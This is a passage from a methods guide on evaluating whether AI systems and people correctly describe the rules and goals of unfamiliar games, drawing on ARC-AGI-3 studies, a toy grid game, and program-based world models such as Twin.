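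- **A:** "The arrow keys move the blue square one cell, and walls stop it. Yellow disappears when the square touches it. You win by reaching grey."
- **B:** "Use the arrows to go to yellow, which vanishes, and then to grey. Grey does nothing until yellow has gone."
- **C:** "It's a maze game. Pick up the item, then head for the exit."

| Description | M1 | M2 | M3 | Dynamics | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
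| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 of 6 | 0 (contradicted) |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 2 (matches) |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 6 | 1 (partial) |

Description B loses a mark because it doesn't explain that each key press moves the square one cell, and it leaves out walls. Description C gets partial credit for "maze", which implies that walls block movement, and for mentioning an item that the player picks up. It gets the order of the goal's two steps right but doesn't connect either step to a tile.

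If the tester added all the marks together, A would score 6 out of 8 and B only 5, so A would rank higher even though it had just seen its stated goal fail and B had described the goal correctly. The tester should note whether each zero is for a false statement, like A's for the goal, or an omission, like B's for walls. B's goal earns full marks even though the record is also consistent with "survive eight moves".

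People applying the same rubric don't always agree. Beger and colleagues had four people classify the same 192 rules separately, and any two of them agreed on 84.8% of the rules on average. Their mean Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.70, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. For the main results, one person classified each rule, a second reviewed it, and the group discussed the doubtful ones.

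Liu and colleagues used language models to help label their much larger collection and checked a sample by hand. They found that 97 of 100 recognition labels and all 30 trigger labels were correct. If the 100 were a random sample, the true accuracy of the recognition labels is probably between about 91% and 99%. Across the 5,565 pairs of a run and a mechanism, that would mean between about 35 and 475 wrong recognition labels. The trigger result is also inconclusive, because even if one trigger label in ten were wrong, a random sample of 30 would contain no errors about 4% of the time.

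These samples are too small to show whether the mistakes cluster in one game or in one kind of evidence, such as recognition inferred from behaviour. The checkers also reviewed existing labels, which may make agreement more likely than labelling from scratch. The results support using the labels for overall comparisons, but a tester relying on the label for one mechanism in one run should check it.

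### Using a language model as the marker

Zheng and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, to apply their rubric. To check the model's marking, two people independently rated 99 of the explanations, 33 at each score level. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.795 between the two people, and 0.84 and 0.79 between the model and each of them, so the model agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the models tested, and its explanations earned some of the lowest marks. This suggests no obvious favouritism, but Zheng and colleagues recommend trying a judge from another model family.

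Beger and colleagues, however, knew of no automatic way to sort their rules and named reliable AI judges as a goal for future work. The difference may come from the marking task. A *HERO'S JOURNEY* judge compares an explanation with one known rule, while a ConceptARC judge who meets an unexpected rule also has to work out whether it fits all the examples. Marking a mechanism in a game is like the *HERO'S JOURNEY* task, but to decide whether a wrong goal is open or contradicted, a judge needs the record of play to check the goal against every move.

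High agreement with people can hide a poor ability to spot wrong answers. The judge in *TactiNavi* agreed with experts on 89.0% of the coach's replies. Its kappa was only 0.48, and the reason is clear when the published rates are applied to 1,000 replies:

| | Experts: wrong | Experts: correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: wrong | 65 | 52 | 117 |
| Judge: correct | 58 | 825 | 883 |
| Total | 123 | 877 | 1,000 |

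The judge missed 58 of the 123 wrong replies, and 52 of the 117 replies it flagged were correct. A judge that marked every reply correct would have agreed with the experts 87.7% of the time, almost as often as this judge did. When most descriptions are right, or most are wrong, the tester should report how well the judge finds the rarer kind. Sampling equal numbers at each score, as Zheng and colleagues did, ensures that the human check includes enough of both kinds.

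Restricting what the judge sees and does can also help. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of how models reason about opponents, gave its judge only the rules of the game and the text of the model's reasoning. The judge had to report what the text stated, with an exact quotation for each item, without filling gaps or assessing whether the text was correct. In *M3-BENCH* (2026), which examines social behaviour in games, the judge turned free text into structured data and did not assign the final scores. The researchers ran the judge five times on each record and took the majority answer, or the median for numbers.

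A tester could combine these ideas by having a judge list the rules in a description, with quotations, before it sees the key. The list would then be compared with the key. For description C, the list would contain an "item" and an "exit" but no yellow or grey tile. A judge that read the key first might assume the item was yellow and give full marks.

### Testing the description on another player

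A tester can give the description to someone who has never seen the game and watch how they play, instead of comparing the description with a key. Studies of how people pass on knowledge show that this can work.

Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*, arranged 80 people in ten chains of eight. Each person played ten small video games, with two lives per game, and wrote a message about each game for the next person in the chain. The first players completed almost 20 levels on average across the ten games, and the average rose by about 1.5 levels with each later position in the chain. Chains got about as far as people who played alone with unlimited lives, and used roughly as many lives. The messages therefore seem to have preserved most of what the earlier players had learned.

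Each new player started with the previous player's message and could edit it, so a good message might be mostly the work of earlier players. This is a drawback for testing a single system. Colas and colleagues avoided it by giving each reader one message from one player who had learned the game alone. Writers had to spend at least 30 seconds on each description and earned a bonus if their reader did well. With 40 people in each group, the median number of attempts needed fell from 4 without advice to 2.25 with it.

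Advice helped most in games with obscure rules or many dangers, and least in games that mainly required fast reactions, such as *aliens*, so a reader's failure in a game like that is weak evidence against the description. About 11% of the messages contained errors, and some of these did harm. In one game, a human player and an AI player both received a false warning that green blocks were dangerous, and neither touched one in the first three attempts. Other players touched them about five times on average over the same period.

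The result also depends on who reads the description. An agent built on the language model LLaMA-3.1-70B did not learn significantly better with human advice, and it solved the first level in only three of the ten games. Colas and colleagues also built an AI player that infers a game's rules as a program, and the same advice reduced its median from 2.5 attempts to 1.25. A tester who used only the LLaMA agent could have concluded that the descriptions were useless.

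A capable reader, however, can make up for a poor description. On level 2 of the toy game, a reader of description B wins in 9 moves. A reader of A walks to grey, sees that nothing happens, and will probably try yellow and then return to grey, taking 15 moves in total. A reader of C has to guess which tile is the item and needs either 9 or 15 moves. All three readers win, so the tester can only tell them apart by the number of moves, and the reader of C may do as well as the reader of B by luck.

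Some texts help a reader without describing the game. "Go right four times, then down four times" clears level 1 but contains neither the rule about yellow nor the goal. When Tessler and colleagues sorted the sentences in players' messages, they found that statements about what to do were about as common as statements about how the game worked, and both kinds predicted the next player's success. They used GPT-3 for the sorting, and it matched human labels on 78.5% of 200 sentences. The reader should therefore play a level with a different layout from any the writer has seen, where memorised directions won't work.

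A reader test also needs two comparison groups. One plays without any description, because people learn these games quickly by themselves. The other receives the answer key, as in the experiments by Battleday and colleagues that gave models a short statement of the rules. The tester can then calculate how much of the possible benefit the description provided:

- share of benefit = (attempts without help − attempts with description) ÷ (attempts without help − attempts with key)

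In the experiment by Colas and colleagues, people needed 4 attempts without help and 2.25 with advice. If readers of a full key had needed 1.5 (an invented figure), the advice would have saved 1.75 attempts and the key 2.5, so the advice would have given 70% of the key's benefit. If readers of the key do no better than people without help, the game is unsuitable for a reader test, however good the description is.

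## Asking for the description

Once the answer key is ready, the tester must decide what to show the system, when to ask and how to word the question. A careless choice can hide something the system understands or give it an answer it had not worked out.

### What the system sees

Usually the system plays the game itself and answers questions about its own run. This tests all of learning a game, including deciding what to try. The drawback is that two systems explore differently and so answer from different evidence. The tester also has to make sure the system still has its record of play when questioned, since some harnesses drop early moves.

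A recording of another player gives every system the same evidence, and the tester can pick one that makes the goal clear. In the toy game, a good recording would show a player clearing level 1, walking to grey in level 2 without winning, then going back for yellow and winning on the fifteenth move. That rules out "reach grey", "survive eight moves" and "reach the bottom right corner". The recording should include the keys pressed, because otherwise the system can't tell whether the square moves by itself. The system can't run experiments while watching, so a recording doesn't test how well it experiments.

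*HERO'S JOURNEY*, the text adventure in which models infer hidden rules from accounts of past quests, works in a similar way. Each account gives a guardian's class and role and lists the actions that defeated it. Zheng and colleagues mix in four accounts that follow no pattern, then have the model face a guardian with a new combination of class and role. The prompt states the goal, so only the rule is hidden. In four of the eight tasks, the rule determines which weapon works. In the other four, it determines an extra step, such as performing a ritual before buying the weapon.

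Still frames need the fewest resources. An AI system shown a single frame can only guess from appearances, so single frames are mainly useful for the recognition check before play. Two frames and the key pressed between them can test one mechanism, but the tester has to choose them carefully. In level 1, the frame after the fourth move shows the blue square where the yellow tile was. The tile could have disappeared or could be underneath the square. Only the next frame, in which the cell is empty, shows that the tile disappeared.

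### When to ask

Psychologists have faced the same choice with people. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) distinguish concurrent reports, given while people are attending to the information, from retrospective reports, given afterwards. By then, memory for individual steps has faded, and the question can also be too general. To answer "How did you do these tasks?", people need an overall account that they may never have formed, so they have to assemble one from whatever comes to mind. Ericsson and Simon trace many inaccurate reports to researchers asking about things people had never attended to, which left them to infer an answer.

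They also explain why some answers are better evidence than others. A person who says yes when asked whether they used subgoals may have answered without consulting their memory. If they name a particular subgoal that fits the record of what they did, the answer is much harder to explain unless they remembered it. A tester should likewise ask the system what the goal is, not whether it has worked it out.

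*A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that concurrent reports generally worked better for studying decisions. They contained more material and gave more insight into intermediate steps. A language model with its whole history in context doesn't forget as a person does, but it can still fit its answer to an outcome it has already seen.

In a game, each time to ask has its own use:

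- *Before any success*, the answer is a goal hypothesis that a win can't have influenced. "Reach grey", three moves into level 1, is a prediction the tester can hold the system to.
- *After each level*, the answers show when the system found each rule and when it dropped a mistaken one.
- *At the end*, the system has the most evidence, and the question can no longer affect play.

A tester who asks only at the end will miss most of the mistakes that players make and then correct. Liu and colleagues found 593 false conclusions about mechanisms in successful AI runs on ARC-AGI-3. The systems later corrected 451 of them, and people corrected 11 of the 15 they voiced. Asking immediately after an event can be too early, because players often take a while to understand what they have seen. On average, people first showed that they recognised a mechanism 90.8 actions after it first operated, compared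 with 24.4 for AI systems with harnesses.

Timing can also make a comparison unfair. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, seven people averaged 0.71 out of 1 for stating the rule, and the best of six models, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.41. But the people wrote down the rule after playing an episode, while the models answered from the accounts alone, so some people may have learned part of the rule from their own failed attempts.

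### How to word the question

The tester can ask an open question, ask about particular points, offer a list of candidates or request advice for another player. For the toy game, the wordings might be:

| Form | Sample wording | In its favour | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | "Describe what is going on in this game and what counts as winning." | Gives away very little | The system may leave out things it knows |
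| Targeted | "What happens if the player presses an arrow key and a wall is in the way?" | Covers one entry in the key | Reveals that walls matter |
| Choice | "Which of these wins the level: reaching grey; removing yellow and then reaching grey; surviving eight moves; none of these?" | Easy to mark | The system may guess, or recognise an answer it couldn't have produced |
| Advice | "Someone new to this game will play a level with a different layout. What should they know?" | Encourages a complete, usable account | The system may give instructions and omit the rules behind them |

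A leading question is easy to write by accident. "Why does the blue square have to remove yellow before going to grey?" contains the entire goal, and a system can earn full marks by rephrasing it. "What is the yellow tile for?" is less obviously leading, but it implies that the tile has a purpose. A system that has only seen level 1 has no particular reason to connect yellow with winning, but this question may lead it to guess that yellow works like a key. "List the objects you have noticed and what, if anything, each one does" can elicit the same information without singling out yellow.

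The safest order is from general to specific. The tester asks the open question, saves the answer, and then asks about anything the answer left out. The tester scores the later answers separately, because the AI may have taken part of their content from the questions.

To collect the rules that models stated, Zheng and colleagues asked which attributes of the guardian matter, what varies about the item, and how one determines the other. They requested an answer "precise enough that someone who had not seen any demonstrations could use it". These targeted questions make the answers easy to mark and compare. But they also reveal that attributes determine items, so the answers can't show whether a model would have noticed on its own that there was a rule.

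In another experiment, they asked two models directly what a new guardian required and compared the accuracy of the answers with a score for success and efficiency in play. On the tasks with an extra step, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.27 higher when answering than when playing. The question included a hint that some guardians require extra steps and a list of the possible actions and timings, whereas the prompt for play contained only a warning that the stated rules might be incomplete. This extra information may account for some of the difference, although Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.11 lower when answering than when playing. The play score also penalises slow successes, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable.

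To measure how much a question gives away, a tester can put it to fresh copies of the system that have seen only the opening frame. Suppose 50% of the fresh copies pick the right goal from a list, and so do 80% of the copies that have played. If the players who haven't worked out the goal guess as well as the fresh copies do, then:

- share that knew the goal = (0.8 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 60%

When fresh copies nearly always choose correctly, the question is useless, however well the players do on it.

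### Thinking aloud

A tester can avoid asking questions during play by having the player talk continuously. Liu and colleagues did this with people recruited online to play the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They told players that "the goal of each game is unknown" and that they would need to experiment and infer it, and asked them to say everything that went through their minds. A tutorial explained the controls but none of the rules.

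Each participant first had 10 minutes to beat a practice game while thinking aloud, and those who failed did not continue. The rest were assigned three games, with up to 60 minutes for each. After about ten seconds of silence, an on-screen message reminded them to keep talking but gave no advice about the game. Liu and colleagues told participants that detail mattered more than speed and paid them for extra time.

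Even people who talk constantly while playing leave things out. Liu and colleagues analyzed only games that people finished, yet they found evidence that players recognized a mechanism for just 78.1% of the required mechanisms that players could have observed. Players may have understood some of the others without mentioning them. In half of the recordings, people also described a mechanism only roughly. One player said that an enemy follows the player's path but didn't say how far behind. A few questions at the end would help fill in such details.

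Thinking aloud would be a poor method if it changed how people think. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, argue that it doesn't change the sequence of thoughts as long as people concentrate on the task and merely voice what comes to mind. They recommend practising on a problem like multiplying 24 by 36, which should produce fragments such as "carry the 2". Fox, Ericsson and Best, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, pooled 94 comparisons of people working with and without verbal reports, and found that the effect of thinking aloud on performance was indistinguishable from zero (r = −0.03). Some tasks, including simple addition, are exceptions, and people generally work more slowly when they talk.

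Ericsson and Simon say that when people have to explain their thinking to someone else, they tend to adopt more orderly strategies, and their performance often changes, usually for the better. The instructions for the ARC-AGI-3 recordings asked for a detailed "think-aloud explanation", so some players may have learned the games better than they would have in silence.

### Whether a model's think-aloud is comparable

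A model's reasoning trace resembles a think-aloud transcript, but a language model uses the text it has already written to produce its next move. Asking it to write down more therefore changes what it works from. People can think without speaking, so the findings about them don't show that the method is harmless for models.

Models also tend to produce a different kind of text. In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026) used 630 remarks by ten students solving chemistry problems in tutoring software. They told OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to act as a novice and supply the next remark. In one condition it saw only the student's previous remark, and in the other it also saw the problem, the student's inputs and the tutor's feedback.

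The model's remarks were longer than the students' and much closer in meaning to what came before. On a similarity scale where 1 means that two texts match in meaning, the model's remarks scored 0.22 higher than the students' when compared with the preceding context, and 0.44 higher when compared with the fuller context. After a student said "Two atoms", the model offered to lay out the problem step by step and worked through a whole solution.

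It also overestimated the students. When asked for the probability that a student would get the next step right, it gave an average of 69% with the short context and 83% with the long one, but the published error figures imply that students succeeded on about 36% of steps. Its yes-or-no predictions were less inflated, at 42% and 56%. A smaller model, WizardLM-2-7B, was overconfident too.

This is only indirect evidence about a model playing a game. GPT-4.1 was imitating someone else's confusion, so the study doesn't show that a model misreports its own reasoning. The prompt was also short and had no examples of novice speech, and GPT-4.1 is now an old model. Still, the study suggests that asking a model to "think aloud" may produce a polished explanation where a person would give fragments, so a tester shouldn't take fluency as a sign that the system was sure of the rule. The tester can ask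 which parts of its explanation the system has confirmed and which are guesses, then compare the answer with the moves.

### When asking changes the player

Asking a system what the goal is can prompt it to form a theory it would not otherwise have formed, so if a tester keeps asking, the score may reflect the effect of the questions as well as the system's own ability. Zheng and colleagues tested several prompts that ask for a hypothesis, using GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.5-27B. Their score multiplies success rate by efficiency. A score of 1 means the system succeeds on the first attempt every time, and 0 means it never succeeds or needs as many attempts as trying every option would take.

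| Method | What the model had to do | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | State a hypothesis, the evidence for it and a reason before each action | −0.004 (p = 0.82) |
| Hypothesis refinement | Propose several rules, check each against every account, then choose one | +0.059 (p = 0.004) |
| IDEA | State a hypothesis and a plan, then revise both after a failure | +0.097 (p < 0.001) |

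Stating a hypothesis before every action made no reliable difference on average. The methods that improved play also had the model check its hypothesis or revise it after a failure. Their significant gains were mainly on the weapon tasks, and no method reliably helped with the extra steps.

Asking may still lower a particular system's score, even though the average effect is near zero. With ReAct, Qwen3.5-27B's score fell from 0.22 to 0.12 on one task and from 0.41 to 0.28 on another. The ordinary prompt already required a brief reason with each action, so the experiment did not compare asking for an explanation with asking for none. The ReAct prompt also included a worked example whose hypothesis adds a contribution from the guardian's class to one from its role. That kind of rule suits the additive tasks but is misleading for most of the others.

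A tester can mostly avoid influencing play by saving the session and questioning a copy, while the original continues without seeing the question or answer. This works only if the copy has all the information the original had. If the provider hides the model's earlier reasoning, a copy rebuilt from the visible moves may lack some of that information. The tester can then check whether questions affect play by comparing scores from runs with and without them. Requests for advice to another player are best left until the end, because explaining things to someone else is the type of report most likely to change how a player thinks.

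### Inferring a goal from someone else's moves

A system that watches a recording has to infer the goal from another player's actions, which researchers call goal recognition. *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* (Gusmão, Oren and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on problems about campus activities, stacking blocks, delivering packages and moving containers with dock robots. Each model received the rules, the starting position, a list of candidate goals and between 10% and 100% of the actions in order. It had to give each goal a probability, name the most likely goal or goals, and then explain its choice.

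The baseline for the models was a program that counts landmarks, which are actions that anyone pursuing a given goal must take. The program ranks goals by the share of their landmarks already completed. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of problems in which the true goal was among those named. Precision gives less credit to answers that name several goals, so an answer that names the true goal and one other counts as half.

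| System | Accuracy, 10% of actions | Accuracy, 50% | Accuracy, 100% | Precision, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark program | 44.8 | 69.0 | 98.8 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 76.7 | 96.9 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 45.5 | 78.5 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 36.4 | 44.8 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 6.8 | 24.5 | 23.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B's lead with 10% of the actions comes partly from hedging. It named 4.9 goals on average, against 1.3 for the landmark program, and its precision was lower. GPT-4o did no better with all the actions than with 10% of them, which suggests it was relying on what seemed plausible from the start. Qwen 3.5-9B often returned nothing.

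The written explanations show several recurring errors. GPT-4o made things up, for example by claiming that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block when several did. Models were overconfident when they had seen little. In one case, GPT-5.4 narrowed the list to four goals, including the right one, and then chose a wrong one. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes mistook a halfway position for the finished state. Models paid less attention to candidates in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o favoured the first. The prompt also didn't mention that actions might be missing, so some models treated the gaps as illegal moves. A tester using recordings or lists should therefore shuffle the candidates between runs and tell the model whether any moves are missing.

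These models had an easier task than a system watching a novel game. They had the rules and a list that contained the answer, and the actions came from plans that reached the goal. Someone playing a novel game may be experimenting or mistaken, and then the moves show what that player *believes* the goal is. A recording that stops when a player reaches grey in level 2 would mislead any viewer who assumed the player knew how to win.

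### Agents without language

The link between moves and beliefs is useful for testing an agent that can't answer questions. An agent trained with PPO, a reinforcement-learning method, learns from reward which actions to choose and produces no sentences, but the tester can write candidate goals and find out which one best explains how the agent plays.

The landmark method adapts easily to the toy game if a landmark is a tile the player must visit. In level 2, "reach grey" has one landmark and the true goal, "remove yellow, then reach grey", has two. An agent that goes down to yellow has completed none of the landmarks for "reach grey" and half of those for the true goal. An agent that walks straight to grey has completed the one landmark for "reach grey" and half of those for the true goal. In level 1, both goals require the same moves, so the method can't distinguish them.

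One visit to yellow could be an accident, so the tester needs many layouts in which the candidate goals require different routes, along with a comparison agent that moves at random. Adding a red tile that does nothing also helps. If the agent visits red as reliably as yellow, it may have learned to touch every coloured tile, a goal that the original list left out. Liu and colleagues' standard for behaviour also applies here. A purposeful move counts as evidence only if its outcome rules out the other plausible explanations.

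Some agents, such as those trained with DreamerV3, also learn to predict what the game will do next. A tester can compare these predictions with the real game to see which mechanisms the agent has learned. If an agent makes no such predictions, the tester can check whether it keeps walking into walls. The agent describes nothing in either check, so any description is the tester's, even if the tester trains a second system to put the agent's behaviour into words. The agent also can't report that it is unsure, so the tester has to estimate this from how consistently it plays across layouts.

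## Asking for a program and running it

A tester can ask the system to describe the game as a program with two functions, one for the dynamics (T) and one for the goal (R). The system then has to choose a specific tile, where a prose phrase like "pick up the item" would leave the tester to guess which one it meant. The tester can run the program and compare each prediction with the real game without interpreting any wording.

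### The example game as a program

After clearing level 1 of the toy game in eight moves, a system might write this in Python:

```python
STEPS = {"up": (-1, 0), "down": (1, 0), "left": (0, -1), "right": (0, 1)}

def next_state(state, key):
    row, column = state["blue"]
    down, across = STEPS[key]
    target = (row + down, column + across)
    new = dict(state, blue=target)
    if target == state["yellow"]:
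        new["yellow"] = None
    return new

def goal_reached(state):
    return state["blue"] == state["grey"]
```

Each function contains a mistake that doesn't yet conflict with the record. `next_state` lets the square go anywhere, because the system has never pressed a key toward a wall. `goal_reached` doesn't check the yellow tile. When the tester runs the program on the eight moves of level 1, the program predicts every position correctly and reports a win only on the eighth move.

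Level 2 exposes the two mistakes through different observations:

| What the player does in level 2 | What the program predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Presses down, then right | The square moves into the wall | The square stays where it is |
| Goes three right and two down, onto grey | The level ends in a win | The level continues |

The walk to grey doesn't test the rule about walls, since no wall is in the way, and bumping into a wall reveals nothing about the goal. Each repair adds one condition:

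```python
    # in next_state, before the square moves
    if target not in state["open_cells"]:
        return state

    # in goal_reached
    return state["blue"] == state["grey"] and state["yellow"] is None
```

The toy game is small enough to check every possible move in level 2. Before that level ends, the game can be in 42 states: 21 positions of the square while yellow is on the board, and 21 after yellow has gone. Each state allows four keys, which makes 168 possible moves. The unrepaired `next_state`, which was right about every move in the record, predicts 114 of these correctly (68%) and fails on the 54 where a wall or the edge is in the way.

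The unrepaired `goal_reached` does much better by this measure, classifying 42 of the level's 43 states correctly, counting the winning one. Its only error is the state where the square is on grey while yellow is still on the board, which is where the two goals differ. Percentage accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to score the dynamics, but it is misleading for the goal.

Code also makes it easy to tell whether a wrong goal is open or contradicted. The tester runs `goal_reached` on every recorded state in which the level did not end. If it returns true for any of them, the system had already seen evidence against its goal.

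### Earlier systems: EMPA and WorldCoder

Before ARC-AGI-3 existed, researchers were building game-playing systems that represent their theory of a game as a program. Tsividis and colleagues compared the people in their 2021 experiments with one such system, EMPA. According to Colas and colleagues, this approach combines planning with Bayesian inference over structured models of a game, and needs about as little play as people do to learn it.

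The AI player that Colas and colleagues built extends the approach by keeping 20 candidate programs at once, changing one rule at a time, and favouring the programs that best reproduce what happened. A tester can therefore see whether the candidates disagree about the goal, which a single program would not show. The drawback is that the researchers use the game language VGDL to fix in advance what a rule can look like, though a game with five kinds of object still allows more than 10^20 possible theories.

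WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) has a language model write the program in ordinary Python instead. As Skoutnev and colleagues describe it, the model writes functions for both the dynamics and the reward, plans with them, and repairs them when a prediction fails. Among the programs that fit the record, it prefers one in which a reward can be reached. *OPINE-World* points out that WorldCoder is given a list of the objects in the scene. In ARC-AGI-3, a system has to identify the objects itself.

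### How Twin plays a game

Twin, the system by Skoutnev and colleagues, starts each game with a program that predicts that nothing ever changes. A language model rewrites this program during play, and the harness decides when the model may act. The process runs as follows:

1. **Replay.** The harness runs every recorded move through the program and compares the predicted grid with the real one, cell by cell.
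2. **Repair.** If any prediction is wrong, the harness groups the errors by action and colour and reports the worst group. The model edits the program until it reproduces the whole record.
3. **Plan.** The harness searches inside the program for the shortest route to a state that `goal_reached` accepts. It looks up to eight moves ahead.
4. **Propose a goal.** If there is no such route, the harness looks up to 14 moves ahead for states that resemble progress, for instance because a colour vanishes or a new one appears. The model rewrites `goal_reached` to describe the most promising candidate, and the harness plans a route there.
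5. **Act.** The harness submits the route one move at a time and records the program's prediction before each move.
6. **Stop at the first mismatch.** If the real grid differs from the prediction, the harness abandons the route, adds the surprising move to the record and returns to step 1.

If the harness finds no candidate goal either, the model makes one exploratory move. These made up 7.1% of the moves it chose, and the rest followed a route already tried in the program. The program's prediction was wrong on 20.1% of moves, so Twin often acted on an imperfect theory and corrected it as it played.

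In the toy game, the replay step would accept the program above after level 1. Suppose level 2 begins with a plan to reach grey. The square reaches grey and the level continues, which rules out "reach grey" as the goal. If the new goal is "remove yellow, then reach grey", the planner may choose a route through a wall, because `next_state` still allows it. The first blocked move then stops the plan and reveals the missing rule that walls block movement.

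### Why the goal gets less evidence

Every move tests `next_state`, but only a completed level can confirm `goal_reached`. Across Twin's 25 runs, Skoutnev and colleagues graded 11,557 moves and 179 completed levels, or about 65 moves per completed level.

A test of a proposed goal can end in three ways. If the system reaches the state it proposed and the level ends, the goal has passed one test, though other goals may fit the same win. If it reaches that state and the level continues, the goal is wrong. If a prediction fails on the way there, the system's description of the dynamics is wrong and the goal remains untested.

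In ARC-AGI-3, when a player completes a level, the next level's opening grid replaces the winning one, so the record never contains a winning grid. It does contain many states that did not win, and a proposed goal should reject all of them. The published version of Twin enforces this rule, but the reported runs relied on an instruction in the prompt.

### Twin's results

Twin cleared 179 of the 183 levels in the public ARC-AGI-3 games and finished 23 of the 25 games. It never used more than twice as many moves as humans in any game. It scored 93.3, while the same model scored 61.1 in Codex, OpenAI's ordinary coding harness. Twin's runs took 91 hours in total and processed 2.6 billion tokens (the units of text a language model reads and writes).

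Twin left two games unfinished, for different reasons. In sc25, it made 647 moves on level 4 but failed because of a hidden countdown. In sp80, its program predicted 92% of moves exactly during play, but Twin made 928 moves on the last level without finding the goal. A description of sp80 based on that program would have deserved high marks for the dynamics but a low mark for the final goal.

Skoutnev and colleagues count 156 correct first goals on those 179 levels (87.2%), but there are several reasons to be cautious about using this figure to measure how well a system guesses the purpose of an unfamiliar game.

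Leaving out the four uncleared levels makes little difference, because Twin reached only two of them, and counting both as failures would lower the figure to 86.2%. A more serious problem is that Twin keeps its program and its memory from one level to the next within a game. Of the 179 levels, 154 came after the first level of their game, when Twin had already seen at least one win. The 23 wrong first guesses could have been on any of the levels, so Twin may have guessed right on as few as 2 of the 25 first levels or as many as all 25.

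Skoutnev and colleagues don't give the figure for first levels, but their appendix lists the moves for every level. Twin took 444 moves in total to clear the 25 first levels, against 873 for the human reference, and used fewer moves than the reference on 24 of them. It therefore can't have spent long searching for the goal in most games. Its goals may still have been wrong, because a first level can be easy to clear with a wrong goal.

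In the game ft09, for example, the goal is to click tiles until their colours satisfy the clues on the board. Twin cleared the first level in four moves, but its `goal_reached` function was based on how that one finished board looked. When the second level appeared, the function reported it as already won. The model then rewrote the goal as a general condition on the clues. A tester can easily check for this error by running the goal function on the opening state of the next level before the system can edit the function.

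The programs did worse on another measurement. Before each move, the harness recorded whether `goal_reached` accepted the program's predicted next grid, which amounts to predicting that the move would finish the level. The programs predicted a win 646 times and were right 138 times (21%). They missed 41 of the 179 wins. Since 156 first goals counted as right but the programs predicted only 138 wins correctly, at least 18 levels with a "right" first goal ended without the program predicting the win. A bad forecast of the winning grid could explain some of these cases. In the game bp35, however, the model had stopped trying to specify the goal, and by the end its function returned false for every state, yet Twin finished all nine levels.

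A tester should report goals on first levels separately and state what counts as a correct goal. A goal function that accepts one winning state is much weaker evidence of understanding than one that accepts wins and rejects near misses across several layouts.

### Fitting the past and predicting untried moves

A program can reproduce every recorded move without containing any of the game's rules if it stores each state, the action taken there and the result. To find out how much Twin's programs had captured beyond the recorded moves, Skoutnev and colleagues tested the final program from each game on moves Twin had never tried.

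They replayed Twin's run in a fresh copy of the game and sampled up to 100 of the states it had visited. From each state, they tried keys that Twin had not pressed there and up to eight clicks that it had made only elsewhere. They compared the next grid the program predicted with the one the real game produced, and counted the prediction as correct only if all 4,096 cells matched. This gave 20,790 tests.

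| Game | Recorded moves reproduced | Untried moves predicted exactly | Cells correct on untried moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| tu93 | 219 of 219 | 98.8% | 100.00% |
| cd82 | 87 of 87 | 56.7% | 99.99% |
| wa30 | 712 of 713 | 9.9% | 99.17% |
| All 25 games | 99.4% | 70.1% | 99.56% |

The gap between 99.4% and 70.1% is the main reason to run a program on new moves as well as old ones. Testing only on recorded moves would barely have distinguished tu93 from wa30, although the first program had learned rules that carry over to new moves and the second had mostly memorised the recorded ones.

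Winning would not have distinguished them either. Twin's program described wa30 poorly, but Twin still finished all nine levels with the maximum score, in 724 moves against 1,843 for the human reference. It could do this because a planner needs correct predictions only along the route it takes, and Twin stops and repairs the program when a prediction fails.

One wrong cell makes a whole prediction wrong, so the percentages don't show how large the errors were. In cd82, 43.3% of the predictions failed, but 90% of the wrong cells were in 11 of the grid's 4,096 positions, all part of a progress bar along the bottom edge. The program seems to have modeled nearly everything on the board correctly but predicted the bar poorly. In wa30, the errors were spread across the playing area and averaged about 34 cells per prediction.

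Scoring individual cells instead would hide the problem. The wa30 program got over 99% of cells right because most of the grid is background that never changes. It is better to use the answer key to record which mechanism each failed prediction involves. The tester can then decide whether the progress bar matters. If it shows how many moves are left, it may well be part of the game.

Measured accuracy also depends on which moves are tested. During play, Twin's programs correctly predicted 79.0% of the moves that were new to them, higher than the 70.1% even though the programs were still unfinished. But Twin had chosen those moves itself, often as part of a plan, so they are not a fair sample of what a player could do. The 70.1% is limited as well, because every test began in a state that Twin had reached, and accuracy in situations far from its route could be much lower.

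Reading the code can show where a program relies on memory. In bp35, a scrolling camera hides most of each level, and Twin's program stored 56 strips of the map as it uncovered them. When the researchers deleted the strips, the program still reproduced 353 of 407 distinct moves, so most of it was general rules. But it predicted empty sky beyond the visible area, even where the exit was.

A program's comments may also not match its code. The comment at the top of the final ft09 program says that a click toggles a tile, but the code moves the tile to the next colour in the level, which is equivalent with two colours but not with three. A tester who asks for a program should decide beforehand whether the comments count as part of the description.

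### When each system commits to a goal

Twin has to write its goal hypothesis as code before the first win to plan a route to that goal. Two similar systems handle the goal differently, which affects what a tester can learn from their programs.

*OPINE-World* keeps two descriptions of the game, one in prose and one in Python. The prose can include candidate goals and unresolved questions from the start. The planner that aims for a win is available only after the system completes its first level, when it has a real win to check its goal function against. To assess a goal hypothesis formed before that win, a tester therefore has to read the prose and score it with a rubric.

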